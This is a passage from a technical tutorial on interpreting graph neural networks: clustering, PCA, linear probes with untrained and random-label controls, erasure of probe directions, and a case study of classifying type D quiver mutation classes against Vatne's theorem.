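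3. Score every combination of one node from each of the three graphs. The basic score multiplies the three embeddings coordinate by coordinate and adds up the products.
4. Start from the highest-scoring combination and keep adding the best one among the neighbours of the nodes just chosen. This grows a subgraph in each of the three graphs.
5. Run the network on the three subgraphs and keep the one with the highest probability for the class.

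PAGE repeats the search from five starting combinations and returns the best result overall as the cluster's prototype. The score in step 3 rewards large embeddings as well as similar ones. For example, three nodes that all have the embedding (1, 1) score 2, while three nodes with the embeddings (3, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2) score 12. Step 5 also runs the network on isolated fragments, which may be out of distribution, as they may be when computing Fidelity−.

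In the BA-house dataset, one class contains complete houses and the other contains incomplete ones. A graph in the first class may have one house or two, and the labels don't record which. The network still placed the one-house and two-house graphs in separate clusters, and PAGE returned a prototype for each. When Shin and colleagues gave PAGE only ten graphs and skipped the clustering, it found a complete house in four of five trials but never found a pair of houses. The clustering therefore let PAGE distinguish one house from two, but PAGE could usually find a house without it.

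The network needs to learn very little to make this distinction. The input features in BA-house already record whether a node belongs to the random part, the head of the motif or its body, so summing them over a graph separates one house from two before any message passing. A second house also adds five nodes to a graph whose random part has only 5 to 10, and because this network pools by summing, it can use that difference in size too.

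Shin and colleagues compared PAGE with the graph generator XGNN. PAGE's prototypes overlapped more with the expected motifs, which is evidence of plausibility. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, PAGE scored 0.52 on BA-house and 0.91 on MUTAG, while XGNN scored 0.25 and 0.69. To test faithfulness, the researchers trained networks on data with up to half the labels corrupted, then correlated each network's test accuracy with the probability it assigned to the prototype. On BA-house, the correlation was 0.73 for PAGE and −0.40 for XGNN. But a house drawn without examining any network might also do well on this test, because accurate networks should recognize houses.

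### Groups that are hidden or merged

PCA ranks directions by variance, but a direction with little variance can still decide the class. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an ordinary neural network trained to answer two separate yes-or-no questions about the same input. One answer was a linear function of the input and the other a complicated nonlinear function. The network answered both perfectly on new inputs, and its last layer performed the same kind of task for each. Yet in the layer before it, the linear answer explained over 50% of the variance and the nonlinear answer only about 5%. The leading components showed clear clusters for the linear answer but no visible pattern for the nonlinear one.

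The order of learning is part of the cause, since training the network on the hard question first narrowed the gap. Lampinen and colleagues also point out that a network can compute a nonlinear function in several ways, which spreads its variance over more directions. The experiment did not use a GNN, but if GNNs have the same bias, a plot might show node counts clearly but miss a condition on cycles. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, the 2024 study that first reported these biases, warns that variance-based analyses in general can neglect features that matter to the computation.

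Looking at more components does not help if the network stores two properties in nearly the same direction. Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò (2025), in *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks*, trained three-layer networks on graphs made from triangles, squares, pentagons and hexagons. One label required a triangle and a hexagon, and the other a square and a pentagon. For each cycle length, they trained a linear probe to recognize nodes on such a cycle, then measured the angles between the probes' directions. With mean pooling, at least two of the four directions nearly coincided in 88% of GCNs and 44% of GINs. The closest pairs were usually triangles with squares and pentagons with hexagons. Some of these networks still classified the graphs very accurately.

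Message passing may explain this overlap. A node on a triangle and a node on a square receive information along many of the same short walks, so their embeddings change in similar ways. Pooling partly separated the properties again, reducing the share of networks with a nearly coinciding pair to 45% for GCNs and 1% for GINs. Clustering only node embeddings may therefore merge motifs that the pooled embeddings keep apart.

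The number of clusters is another source of error, because k-means returns *k* clusters even when the data has no separate groups. PAGE assumes that the user already knows how many explanations each class has, and Shin and colleagues used two clusters for every dataset. They acknowledge this as the method's main limitation. Someone looking for an unknown rule usually doesn't know the number, so a candidate rule is more convincing if it still appears with several values of *k* and several starting points.

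### Graph size and untrained networks

With sum pooling, every node adds a vector to the total, so larger graphs tend to have larger embeddings. Size can dominate the first component, as in the example of the four graphs. Pertl and colleagues removed the leading direction before measuring the angles between pooled embeddings, because it may reflect little more than the embeddings' overall magnitude. Node embeddings have a similar problem with degree, the number of neighbours, because a node with ten neighbours adds up more messages than a node with two.

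Graph size can also correlate with class, which makes the mistake harder to notice. In NCI1, a dataset of molecules, one class makes up 62% of the smaller half of the graphs but only 19% of the largest tenth, according to *Accurate and Scalable Estimation of Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks* (2024). A cluster of just the largest molecules would belong mostly to the other class. Its members would also share many chemical groups, because large molecules have room for more of them. A person examining the cluster could easily mistake one of those groups for the rule the network learned.

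The network may be using graph size. A simple first check is to colour the plot by node count, then compare graphs of equal size from different clusters. Matching by node count may not be enough, since other structural properties also change with size. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) describes it as an open question which of these properties control how well a network transfers to graphs of a different size.

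Clusters can appear without any training. The toy network in the first section had no learned weights, yet it gave a triangle and a path different embeddings. Shin and colleagues justify their clustering partly with a theorem that some GNN can match the WL test's colouring of nodes, so graphs with the same colour counts get the same pooled embedding. Their method depends on the converse, that graphs with different motifs get clearly different embeddings. The theorem also proves only that suitable weights exist, so it isn't evidence that training produced the clusters.

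They compared a trained network with an untrained one, but only for attribution. When they applied GNNExplainer to PAGE's prototype for BA-house, 85% of the total node score fell on the house. The reported gain from training was about 5%, which implies that the untrained network reached about 81%. The natural control for clustering is to repeat the analysis on the same architecture with random weights, as researchers do with linear probes. If the same groups appear, they are not evidence of what the network learned.

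Networks with random weights do not always separate different graphs, though. *Zero-One Laws of Graph Neural Networks* (2023) studies such networks on random graphs and finds that the node embeddings converge to a constant as the graphs grow. Mean pooling should then give nearly the same vector to different graphs of the same size. For GCNs, this happened at around 1,000 nodes, far more than the graphs in BA-house or NCI1 have.

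### Whether the output depends on the cluster

Even a cluster that training produced may have no effect on the prediction. Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues plotted each layer's embeddings of the Grid-House graphs with t-SNE. In the first layer after pooling, their GIN separated graphs with only a grid from graphs with only a house, although both belong to the negative class. All three candidate rules from the first section could produce these groups, so the plot does not distinguish between the rules. Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues treat such clusters as a source of hypotheses to test by other means.

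One way to test the clusters is to change a graph's embedding and run the rest of the network on it. In the example with red and blue nodes, graph A has the embedding (3, 1) and belongs to the cluster of small graphs. Adding (4, 4) moves it to (7, 5), in the cluster of large graphs, but the network still classifies it as having more red nodes than blue. The output does not depend on which cluster the graph is in. Replacing each embedding with its cluster's centre leads to the same conclusion. The centres, (3, 3) and (7, 7), have equal red and blue counts, so the network can no longer classify any graph. Keeping only the first principal component also makes the counts equal, so it loses all the information about the class despite retaining 83% of the variance.

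Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, ran replacement tests of this kind on small Transformers they had trained to match brackets. They replaced the vectors that control attention with either their projections onto a few leading directions or the nearest k-means centre. On familiar bracket structures, four dimensions were enough to reproduce nearly all the original predictions. On new structures, the original model remained almost perfectly accurate, but the simplified one often disagreed with it. A cluster-based rule for a GNN could fail in the same way on graphs larger than those used to find the clusters, even if it passes every replacement test on the smaller ones.

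## Testing for a named property with a linear classifier

Clusters can suggest that a network separates graphs by some property, but someone has to judge whether the clusters match it. A linear probe instead scores how well a linear function of the embeddings predicts a property the researcher names in advance, such as the number of squares in a graph.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

1. Freeze the network so that its weights no longer change.
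2. Run it on a sample of graphs and record the embedding of each graph (or node) at one layer.
3. Compute the property directly from each graph.
4. On part of the sample, fit a linear function that predicts the property from the embedding. For a yes-or-no property this is a linear classifier, and for a number it is a linear regression.
5. Score the predictions on the rest of the sample.

Classifiers usually get an accuracy or an AUC. The usual score for a regression is

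R² = 1 − (sum of the probe's squared errors) / (sum of squared errors when always predicting the mean).

A perfect probe has an R² of 1, and one that does no better than predicting the mean has an R² of 0. On new graphs, R² can be negative. Akhondzadeh, Lingam and Bojchevski (2023), in *Probing Graph Representations*, report −278 for a probe that uses a GIN's representations to predict one measure of how a molecule's mass is spread in space.

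The probe is linear for two reasons. The next layer of the network begins by taking linear combinations of the embedding, so the network can easily use anything a linear probe can extract. A more flexible probe might also compute the property itself from whatever information about the graph the embedding retains. However, a linear probe can miss information that is present in another form. For example, an embedding that contains the numbers of nodes and edges determines the graph's density (the share of possible edges that exist), but density is not a linear function of those two numbers.

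A high score shows that a linear function of the embeddings can predict the property, at least for graphs like those in the sample, but it does not show that the network uses the property. For the network from the previous section that compares red and blue nodes, a probe would predict the total number of these nodes perfectly, even though the class depends only on the difference. This is a counterexample to the argument by Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues that a property one can predict from the embeddings must be useful for the network's task. Similarly, the 99.7% accuracy of a linear classifier on the embeddings of the quiver network trained by He, Jenne and colleagues does not by itself show that the network uses the property the classifier predicts.

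### Squares and triangles in the Grid-House networks

Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues expected networks trained on their Grid-House data to count squares, because positive graphs have five squares, graphs with only a grid have four, and graphs with only a house have one. The house also has a triangle.

They generated 2,000 graphs, used 80% for training, and compared three architectures. The GCN had four message-passing layers, the GIN had two, and the graph attention network (GAT) had three. A GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour's message. Each model had two or three dense layers after pooling. They trained each model 20 times and probed its most accurate run. The accuracies were 0.90 for the GCN, 0.97 for the GAT and 1.00 for the GIN.

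The table gives R² for four of the properties they tested. A dash means that the fit did not converge.

| Network and layer | Squares | Triangles | Density | Nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, after pooling | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| GCN, last dense layer | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.45 | – |
| GIN, after pooling | 0.87 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| GIN, first dense layer | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.72 | – |
| GIN, last dense layer | 0.88 | 0.11 | – | – |
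| GAT, after pooling | 0.87 | 0.89 | – | 0.54 |
| GAT, first dense layer | 0.64 | 0.17 | 0.33 | – |
| GAT, last dense layer | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.25 | – |

The number of squares has the highest score in every row except the one for the GAT after pooling, where the number of triangles scores slightly higher. Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues take this as confirmation that the networks use squares to solve the task. They also report a correlation of 0.992 between a model's accuracy and its highest probe score.

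They expected weight penalties to sharpen the representation of squares, and they expected dropout, which randomly disables neurons during training, to blur it. This roughly held for the GCN, whose best score for squares rose from 0.77 to 0.86 with the penalty and fell to 0.74 with dropout. The GIN's best score instead fell from 0.93 to 0.89 with the penalty and stayed at 0.93 with dropout.

### What the class label alone would score

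The number of squares is closely tied to the class, so a probe can predict it fairly well from the class alone. If the two classes are equally common and half the negative graphs contain a grid, the average number of squares is 3.75 and the variance is 2.69. A probe that detects only the class does best by predicting 5 for positive graphs and 2.5 for negative ones. Its error is then 0 on every positive graph and 1.5 on every negative one, so its mean squared error is 0.5 × 2.25 = 1.125 and its R² is 1 − 1.125/2.69, or about 0.58. If the random part of each graph contains no triangles, the same calculation gives an R² of 0.33 for the number of triangles.

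Only the part of a score above 0.58 can be evidence of counting. The GAT's dense layers, at 0.64 and 0.63, barely exceed that. The correlation of 0.992 is also weaker evidence of counting than it looks, because a more accurate network separates the classes better, which raises the score for squares whether or not the network counts them.

The GIN's 0.93 is well above the baseline, so its embeddings contain more than the class. But every positive graph has exactly five squares, so the only thing left to explain is which motif a negative graph contains, and a network can represent that without counting anything. The table gives the best possible R² for four hypothetical embeddings, assuming, as in the first section, that the random part of each graph is a tree and that a single edge attaches each motif.

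| What the embedding contains | Squares | Triangles |
|---|---|---|
| The class only | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| The number of edges minus the number of nodes | 0.93 | 0.03 |
| The number of squares | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| One number for "has a grid", another for "has a house" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The GIN's first dense layer, with 0.93 for squares and 0.89 for triangles, looks most like the last row. This result therefore fits a network that detects the two motifs separately better than one that keeps only a count of squares.

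A single graded number could explain the scores of 0.88 and 0.11 for the GIN's last dense layer. If that number were 0 for graphs with only a house, 0.4 for graphs with only a grid and 1 for graphs with both, the scores would be 0.87 and 0.07. The last layer presumably holds the class scores, so its high R² for squares may mean only that the network rejects graphs with only a house more strongly than graphs with only a grid.

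Comparing the number of edges with the number of nodes would also give 0.93 for squares, but the GIN probably did not rely on that comparison alone. It pooled by averaging, which gives the difference between the two counts divided by the number of nodes. This ratio is 0.2 both for a 15-node graph with a grid (3/15) and for a 25-node graph with both motifs (5/25), so it can't explain perfect accuracy.

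New graphs could separate the remaining explanations. For instance, attaching five plain squares to a random tree gives a graph with five squares but no grid and no house. If the probe's direction tracks the number of squares, a probe fitted to the ordinary graphs should predict about 5 for these new graphs.

### Average degree and toxicity

Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues also probed networks trained on ClinTox, a set of 1,491 drug compounds labelled toxic or non-toxic. Their GIN had the highest accuracy, 0.93. That would be a weak result if most of the compounds were non-toxic, because always answering "non-toxic" might do as well.

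| Property | First message-passing layer | After pooling | Last dense layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of nodes | 1.00 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Average degree | 0.53 | 0.81 | – |
| Spectral radius | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Algebraic connectivity | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.02 |
| Density | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.00 |

The spectral radius is the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix, which records the pairs of nodes that share an edge. Algebraic connectivity, another eigenvalue, measures how well connected the graph is. The score for squares was 0.00 at every layer where the fit converged.

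The perfect score for the number of nodes before pooling probably comes from how the researchers built the probe's input. They made one vector per graph by sorting the node embeddings by length, joining them end to end and filling the remaining space with zeros. A linear probe can estimate the number of nodes from how much of the vector is filled.

After pooling, average degree ranked first and the spectral radius second. Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues treat average degree as a measure of valency, the number of bonds an atom can form. They say that atoms with a high valency, such as sulphur with six, are less compatible with living things than hydrogen or oxygen. They associate a high spectral radius with reactive, less stable molecules, and conclude that the GIN's strategy agrees with what chemists know about toxicity.

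The connection between average degree and valency is mistaken. A connected molecule with *N* atoms and *r* independent rings has *N* − 1 + *r* bonds, so its average degree is 2 + 2(*r* − 1)/*N*. This depends on the number of rings and the size of the molecule, not on how the bonds are distributed among the atoms. Sulphur hexafluoride, in which one sulphur atom has six neighbours, and an unbranched chain of seven atoms both have an average degree of 12/7. The spectral radius distinguishes them, at 2.45 for sulphur hexafluoride and 1.85 for the chain.

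The probe results for the last layer are a second problem. If that layer holds the class scores, as its position suggests, an R² of 0.07 means a correlation of only about 0.26 between the network's prediction and the spectral radius. The fit for average degree did not converge in that layer. The pooled embeddings encode both properties, but if the network predicted toxicity mainly from either one, its predictions should correlate more strongly with that property.

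### Untrained networks and random labels

Average degree can also be easy to predict from an untrained network. In the toy network from the first section, the messages at each node add up to its degree, so averaging these sums over the nodes gives the average degree exactly, with no learned weights. A high score on a trained network is therefore hard to interpret without the score for the same architecture with random weights.

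Akhondzadeh and colleagues made this comparison for networks that process molecules and found that randomly initialized models encode as much information about certain properties as trained ones. They also fitted probes to the raw input features. Averaged over ten substructures, such as benzene rings, the AUC was 84.4 for the raw features, 79.9 for a trained GIN and 92.5 for a trained GCN. The substructures were therefore harder to detect with a linear probe from the GIN's embeddings than from the raw features. Graph transformers, which let distant atoms exchange information directly, scored between 96.5 and 99.6.

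Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues report no results for an untrained network. Their "control" models are trained networks without a weight penalty or dropout. *Knowledge Probing for Graph Representation Learning (2024)* describes further probes for centrality, paths and substructures. As researchers test graph embeddings for more properties, the need for untrained baselines grows.

Random labels can also be used to check the probe itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from the embeddings of ELMo, a language model. In their control task, each word in the vocabulary gets a random part of speech and keeps it wherever it occurs. A probe can do well on this task only by recognizing words and memorizing their labels. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task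 minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer barely helped on the real task but made memorizing much easier, which is a practical reason to use linear probes. A linear probe was about equally accurate on an untrained network (96.3%) and on ELMo's second layer (96.6%), but its selectivity was 20.6 on the untrained network and 31.4 on the trained layer. Hewitt and Liang infer that the probe relied much more on word identity when it used the untrained network.

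*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind this measure that a high control score must be due to the probe alone, since the embeddings may also help with the random labels. The paper's new kind of probe scored 74.48% on the control task, only about 20 points below its score on the real task. This made it the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other experiments pointed the opposite way.

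The random-label control used for words is hard to apply to whole graphs. A probe can learn a word's random label because the word recurs, but Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues removed duplicate graphs from their data. If every graph had its own random label, any probe would score at chance on new graphs.

For numerical properties, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles the true values among the examples and compares the errors before and after. On Grid-House, shuffling across all the graphs would break the link with the class as well as with squares, so a probe that detects only the class would still pass. Shuffling within each class avoids this, because the class-only probe would then score 0.58 on both the real and the shuffled values. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for language models.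 Its probes predict whether inserting a hidden state from a chain of reasoning steps helps the model recover the answer, and early positions in the chain succeed more often than later ones. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat a control that shuffled the labels only among states at the same position, which showed that they had detected more than the position.

A control for Grid-House could also swap the two negative counts, assigning 4 to graphs with a house and 1 to graphs with a grid. An embedding with separate numbers for the two motifs would predict the false counts just as well as the true ones. An embedding containing only the number of squares would score 1.00 on the true counts and 0.03 on the false ones.

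*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still treats high selectivity as a sign that the embeddings encode the property. Whether this inference holds depends on what the random labels preserve. Akhondzadeh and colleagues mention randomized properties as one possible control for graph probes, and Pelletreau-Duris and colleagues report none.

### Erasing a direction from the embedding

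Even a probe that passes these controls shows only that the information is present. To test whether the network uses it, one can remove the probe's direction from the embedding and run the remaining layers. If **w** is the vector of the probe's weights, **h** an embedding and **m** the average embedding, the altered embedding is

**h** − **w** · ( **w**·(**h** − **m**) ) / ( **w**·**w** ).

The probe then makes the same prediction for every graph. *LIBERTy* (2026) defines the effect of a concept in a language model as the resulting change in the model's predictions.

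For example, suppose a Grid-House network stores 1 or 0 for "has a grid" and 1 or 0 for "has a house", and predicts the positive class when the two numbers add up to more than 1.5. The number of squares is four times the first number plus the second, so **w** is (4, 1). The average embedding is (0.75, 0.75).

| Graph | Embedding | Sum | After erasing squares | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House only | (0, 1) | 1 | (0.65, 1.16) | 1.81 |
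| Grid only | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.94, −0.01) | 0.93 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 2 | (0.71, 0.93) | 1.63 |

The erasure makes the network misclassify every graph that has only a house. The network only checks for two motifs, but a researcher might conclude from this result that it counts squares. The test does show that the output depends on this direction. However, the researcher chose the name "number of squares", and the same direction also carries information about each motif. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) makes the related point that removing a concept can show whether a model uses it but not how.

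Overlapping directions cause the same difficulty in trained GNNs. Pertl and colleagues found that the probe directions for triangles, squares, pentagons and hexagons all nearly coincided in 15% of GCNs with mean pooling and in about 1% of GINs. Erasing the direction for squares from such a network would erase every kind of cycle they tested.

The removal may also be incomplete or too destructive. *LEACE* (2023) reports that an older method removed hundreds of dimensions from the language model BERT and still left some information about parts of speech. LEACE uses an exact formula that removes all linear information about a concept while changing the embeddings as little as possible. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) recommends checking the removal with a separate probe trained only on unaltered embeddings. If the removal is complete, this probe should assign equal probability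 to every value of the concept.

Erasure and probing can single out different layers for the same property. When *LEACE* erased parts of speech from BERT one layer at a time, the effect on BERT's predictions was concentrated in layer 11, whereas probes predict parts of speech best from earlier layers. In a GNN, too, the layer where a probe has the highest R² may not be the one where the property affects the output.

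No published study seems to have applied this test to a probe's direction in a GNN. In the closest experiment, Akhondzadeh and colleagues changed the input instead. They deleted a chemical group from each molecule, filled the free bonds with hydrogen, and compared the embeddings before and after. For the amide group, the embeddings all moved in much the same direction. This shows that removing the group changes the embeddings consistently, but not that the network's prediction depends on that change. Deleting a group also makes a molecule smaller, so part of the shared direction may represent size.

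Sparse autoencoders don't require anyone to name a property first. They learn a long list of directions and approximate each embedding as a weighted sum of a few of them. A person then examines the inputs for which each direction is active. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) applies this method to the node embeddings of GraphCast, a GNN that forecasts weather, and finds directions that correspond to interpretable physical features. Someone using the method to recover a structural rule would still have to show that the GNN's predictions depend on the directions it finds.

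### Messages that turned out to be forces

In *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020) had a better reason to expect a particular linear relation. They simulated 4 or 8 particles that interacted through springs, electric charges or gravity-like forces, and trained a GNN to predict each particle's acceleration. Every particle was a node with an edge to every other. The network computed a message for each pair, summed the messages arriving at each particle, and passed the sum to a second small network that predicted the acceleration.

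Forces add up in the same way. If the predictions are perfect for any number of particles, the second network must turn one message into one force, and a sum of messages into the sum of the corresponding forces. It therefore has to be linear in the messages. If a message also has exactly as many numbers as a force has components, this linear function can be inverted, so each message is a linear transformation of the true force. (The argument leaves out mass.)

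Cranmer and colleagues tested this by reversing an ordinary probe. They took the two or three message components that ranked highest by variance, or by a related measure for one design, and tried to predict them from the true force. A high R² means that these components contain little besides the force, whereas an ordinary probe can succeed even when the embedding contains many other things. The table covers four force laws, each in two and three dimensions. The last column shows how often a formula search recovered the law.

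| Message design | R² | Laws recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 numbers | 0.00–0.04 | 0 of 8 |
| As many numbers as the force has | 0.95–1.00 | 8 of 8 |
| 100 numbers, penalty on their absolute values | 0.98–1.00, but 0.00 for charges | 6 of 8 |
| 100 random numbers, penalty on the information they carry | 0.19–0.88 | 4 of 8 |

The unconstrained network scored almost zero, although it predicted accelerations about as well as the others. On springs in two dimensions, its test error was 0.047, compared with 0.046 for the network with short messages. Its messages must contain the forces in some form, but the forces are apparently spread over many components. An ordinary probe using all 100 components might have found them.

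To find a formula, the researchers used symbolic regression, a search that combines variables, constants and operations such as addition and division into candidate equations. It favours equations that reduce the error a lot for little extra complexity. For springs in two dimensions, the search described one message component as

1.36Δ*y* + 0.60Δ*x* − (0.60Δ*x* + 1.37Δ*y*)/*r* − 0.0025,

where Δ*x* and Δ*y* are the displacements between two particles and *r* is their distance. This is nearly (0.60Δ*x* + 1.36Δ*y*)(1 − 1/*r*). The components of the force from a spring of natural length 1 are proportional to Δ*x*(1 − 1/*r*) and Δ*y*(1 − 1/*r*), so the formula is a weighted sum of them, as the argument predicted. The search did not know the law, although the researchers helped it by supplying displacements and distances. The same search on the raw data for all the particles, without the GNN to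 break up the problem, found no meaningful equation.

Cranmer and colleagues then tried a problem with no known answer, predicting the density of matter around clumps of dark matter from the properties of neighbouring clumps. The GNN used only one of its 100 message components. Symbolic regression gave a formula with an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand.

They repeated the experiment without the densest 20% of the clumps and recovered a formula of the same form. On the withheld clumps, the network's average error was 0.142 and the formula's was 0.089. The formula predicts dark matter better than the network does, but this makes it a worse description of the network, because the gap in average error means their predictions differ by at least 0.053 on average. The researchers had also refitted the formula's constants to the data instead of to the network's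 output, which improves the formula's predictions but does not make it reproduce the network's mistakes.

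## Recovering a known rule: quivers of type D

He et al. applied edge attribution, PCA and a linear classifier to a single network that they had trained to sort quivers into mutation classes. Mathematicians had already proved an exact rule for quivers of type D, so the researchers could compare what they found in the network with a theorem. Because they knew the theorem when they began, they also knew which motifs to look for.

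### How mutation changes a quiver

Mutation at a node *j* has three steps:

1. For every path *i* → *j* → *k*, add an arrow from *i* to *k*.
2. Reverse every arrow that starts or ends at *j*.
3. Wherever two arrows now run in opposite directions between the same two nodes, delete both.

Suppose the quiver is the path *i* → *j* → *k*. Step 1 adds *i* → *k*, and step 2 turns the original arrows into *j* → *i* and *k* → *j*. The result is *i* → *k* → *j* → *i*, an oriented triangle. A second mutation at *j* adds *k* → *i*, which cancels *i* → *k*, and reverses the other two arrows, restoring the original quiver. Mutating twice at the same node always undoes the change. Mutating the original quiver at its end node *i* only reverses the arrow *i* → *j*, because no path passes through *i*.

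Type A consists of all the quivers that mutation can produce from a path. Four of them have three nodes: the oriented triangle and the three ways of directing the arrows of a path. Type D starts instead from a path that forks at one end, so that two leaves (nodes with a single neighbour) are joined to the same node. The directions of the starting arrows don't matter, because any two quivers with the same underlying tree are mutation equivalent.

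For quivers without parallel arrows, *The number of elements in the mutation class of a quiver* (2008) gives a simpler version of the rule. For each path *i* → *j* → *k*, mutation at *j* deletes the arrow *k* → *i* if there is one, and otherwise adds *i* → *k*. It then reverses the arrows at *j*. The table shows this rule applied to a type D quiver with five nodes, in which the leaves *a* and *b* are attached to *c*.

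| Step | Arrows afterwards | Subtype |
|---|---|---|
| Start | *a*→*c*, *b*→*c*, *c*→*x*, *x*→*y* | I |
| Mutate at *c* | *c*→*a*, *c*→*b*, *a*→*x*, *b*→*x*, *x*→*c*, *x*→*y* | II |
| Mutate at *a* | *x*→*a*, *a*→*c*, *c*→*b*, *b*→*x*, *x*→*y* | III |
| Mutate at *c* | *a*→*b*, *b*→*c*, *c*→*a*, *b*→*x*, *x*→*a*, *x*→*y* | IV |

Three mutations can make the fork unrecognizable. It is hard in general to decide whether a sequence of mutations connects two quivers, so a condition someone can check by looking at the quiver is valuable.

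### Vatne's theorem

Vatne (2008), in *The mutation class of Dₙ quivers*, proved such a condition for type D. A quiver with at least four nodes belongs to type D if and only if it fits one of the four subtypes in the table. Each subtype combines a motif with one or more pieces of type A. Each piece shares one node with the motif, called its connecting node. Within the piece, this node must have either at most one arrow or two arrows that belong to the same triangle. A piece can be a single node, in which case it adds nothing to the motif.

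- **Subtype I:** two leaves hang from the same node, which is the connecting node of a type A piece.
- **Subtype II:** two oriented triangles share an arrow. Each end of the shared arrow carries a type A piece, and the other two nodes have no further arrows.
- **Subtype III:** four arrows form an oriented 4-cycle. Two opposite corners carry type A pieces, and the other two have no further arrows.
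- **Subtype IV:** an oriented cycle of any length from three upwards forms the centre. Any of its arrows may also belong to an oriented triangle whose third node lies off the cycle. Vatne calls this triangle a spike, and its outer node carries a type A piece. No other arrows touch the central cycle.

In the last row of the five-node example, the central cycle is *a* → *b* → *c* → *a*. It has one spike, whose outer node is *x*, and the piece *x* → *y* is attached at *x*.

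Vatne first proves that mutation can turn every quiver on the list into the forked path. He then proves that mutating a quiver on the list at any node gives another quiver on the list, so the list is complete. For instance, mutating at a node on a central cycle of length four or more shortens the cycle by one, and mutating at the outer node of a spike lengthens the cycle by one.

The four descriptions also let us count the quivers of each subtype. Removing the connecting node from a type A piece leaves nothing, one smaller piece (which was joined to it by an arrow in either direction) or two smaller pieces (which were joined to it by a triangle). The number of pieces with *k* nodes and a marked connecting node is therefore the *k*th Catalan number (1, 2, 5, 14 and so on, up to 4,862 for nine nodes). For quivers with 11 nodes, this gives the following counts.

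| Subtype | What varies | Quivers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Directions of the two leaf arrows (3 ways) and a nine-node piece | 14,586 | 45.5% |
| II | Two pieces with nine nodes in total | 7,072 | 22.1% |
| III | The same, but swapping the pieces changes nothing | 3,536 | 11.0% |
| IV | Length of the cycle, and the spikes and their pieces | 6,872 | 21.4% |

The total, 32,066, equals the number of type D quivers on which He and colleagues tested their network. They tested it on the entire class, so their results for type D at this size have no sampling error.

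### The network and its training data

The network classified quivers into six classes: types A, D and E, and an affine version of each. Type E starts from a path with one extra node attached to its third node. Affine type A starts from a closed cycle whose arrows do not all point the same way round, and affine type D starts from a path that forks at both ends. Affine type A covers several mutation classes, which share a single label here.

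He et al. trained their network on about 70,000 quivers with up to 10 nodes. For types A and D and their affine versions, they included every quiver with 7 to 10 nodes. Type E has infinitely many quivers from 10 nodes upwards, so there they included only those within eight mutations of the starting quiver. The test quivers all had 11 nodes, so none belonged to affine type E, which exists only for 7, 8 and 9 nodes.

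The network is a GIN with four message-passing layers, each producing 32 numbers per node, and it pools by summing. It treats the two directions of an arrow differently:

new *h*(*v*) = ReLU( *W* *h*(*v*) + sum of φ₁(*h*(*u*), *e*) over arrows *u* → *v* + sum of φ₂(*h*(*w*), *e*) over arrows *v* → *w* ).

Here *W* is a learned linear map plus a constant, φ₁ and φ₂ are small neural networks, *e* is the number of parallel arrows, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The direction of the arrows matters for this task even in a triangle, which is of type A if its arrows all point the same way round and of affine type A if one points the other way.

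The researchers trained the network ten times and analysed the version with the best test accuracy, 99.2%. Choosing it this way slightly inflates the figure, but they used the test set only to decide whether a network was good enough to be worth explaining.

Howard, Qi and Silva (2026), in *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, built a smaller version of the experiment for a tutorial. Their network also had four layers of width 32, but it only had to distinguish type A from type D. After training on 800 quivers with 7 or 8 nodes, it classified 99 of 100 quivers with 9 nodes correctly. This supports the claim that such networks can classify quivers slightly larger than those they trained on. It doesn't test how He and colleagues interpreted their own network, because the tutorial covers only classification.

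### What the masks and the embeddings showed

He and colleagues trained PGExplainer on 1,000 random training quivers for five passes. They then showed its mask for one 11-node quiver of each subtype:

- For subtype I, it highlighted five arrows: the two leaf arrows and a triangle next to them.
- For subtype II, it highlighted all five arrows of the two joined triangles.
- For subtype III, it highlighted the four arrows of the 4-cycle.
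- For subtype IV, it highlighted a central cycle of five arrows and a spike.

These highlights match Vatne's motifs closely, although in the first quiver three of the five highlighted arrows belong to the type A piece. PGExplainer's optional connectivity penalty, which favours connected shapes over scattered fragments, was switched on and may have helped. Four pictures are also a small sample. Since the theorem specifies the motif in every type D quiver, one could compute an AUC over the whole class, as Luo and colleagues did for planted motifs.

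The masks also highlighted arrows at the opposite end of the quiver, where Vatne's theorem requires nothing in particular. He et al. had a good explanation, which is that many quivers of affine type D have a type D motif at each end, so a network that has to separate type D from affine type D needs information about the far end. Here the masks fit the network's task better than they fit the theorem, which is hard to attribute to wishful reading.

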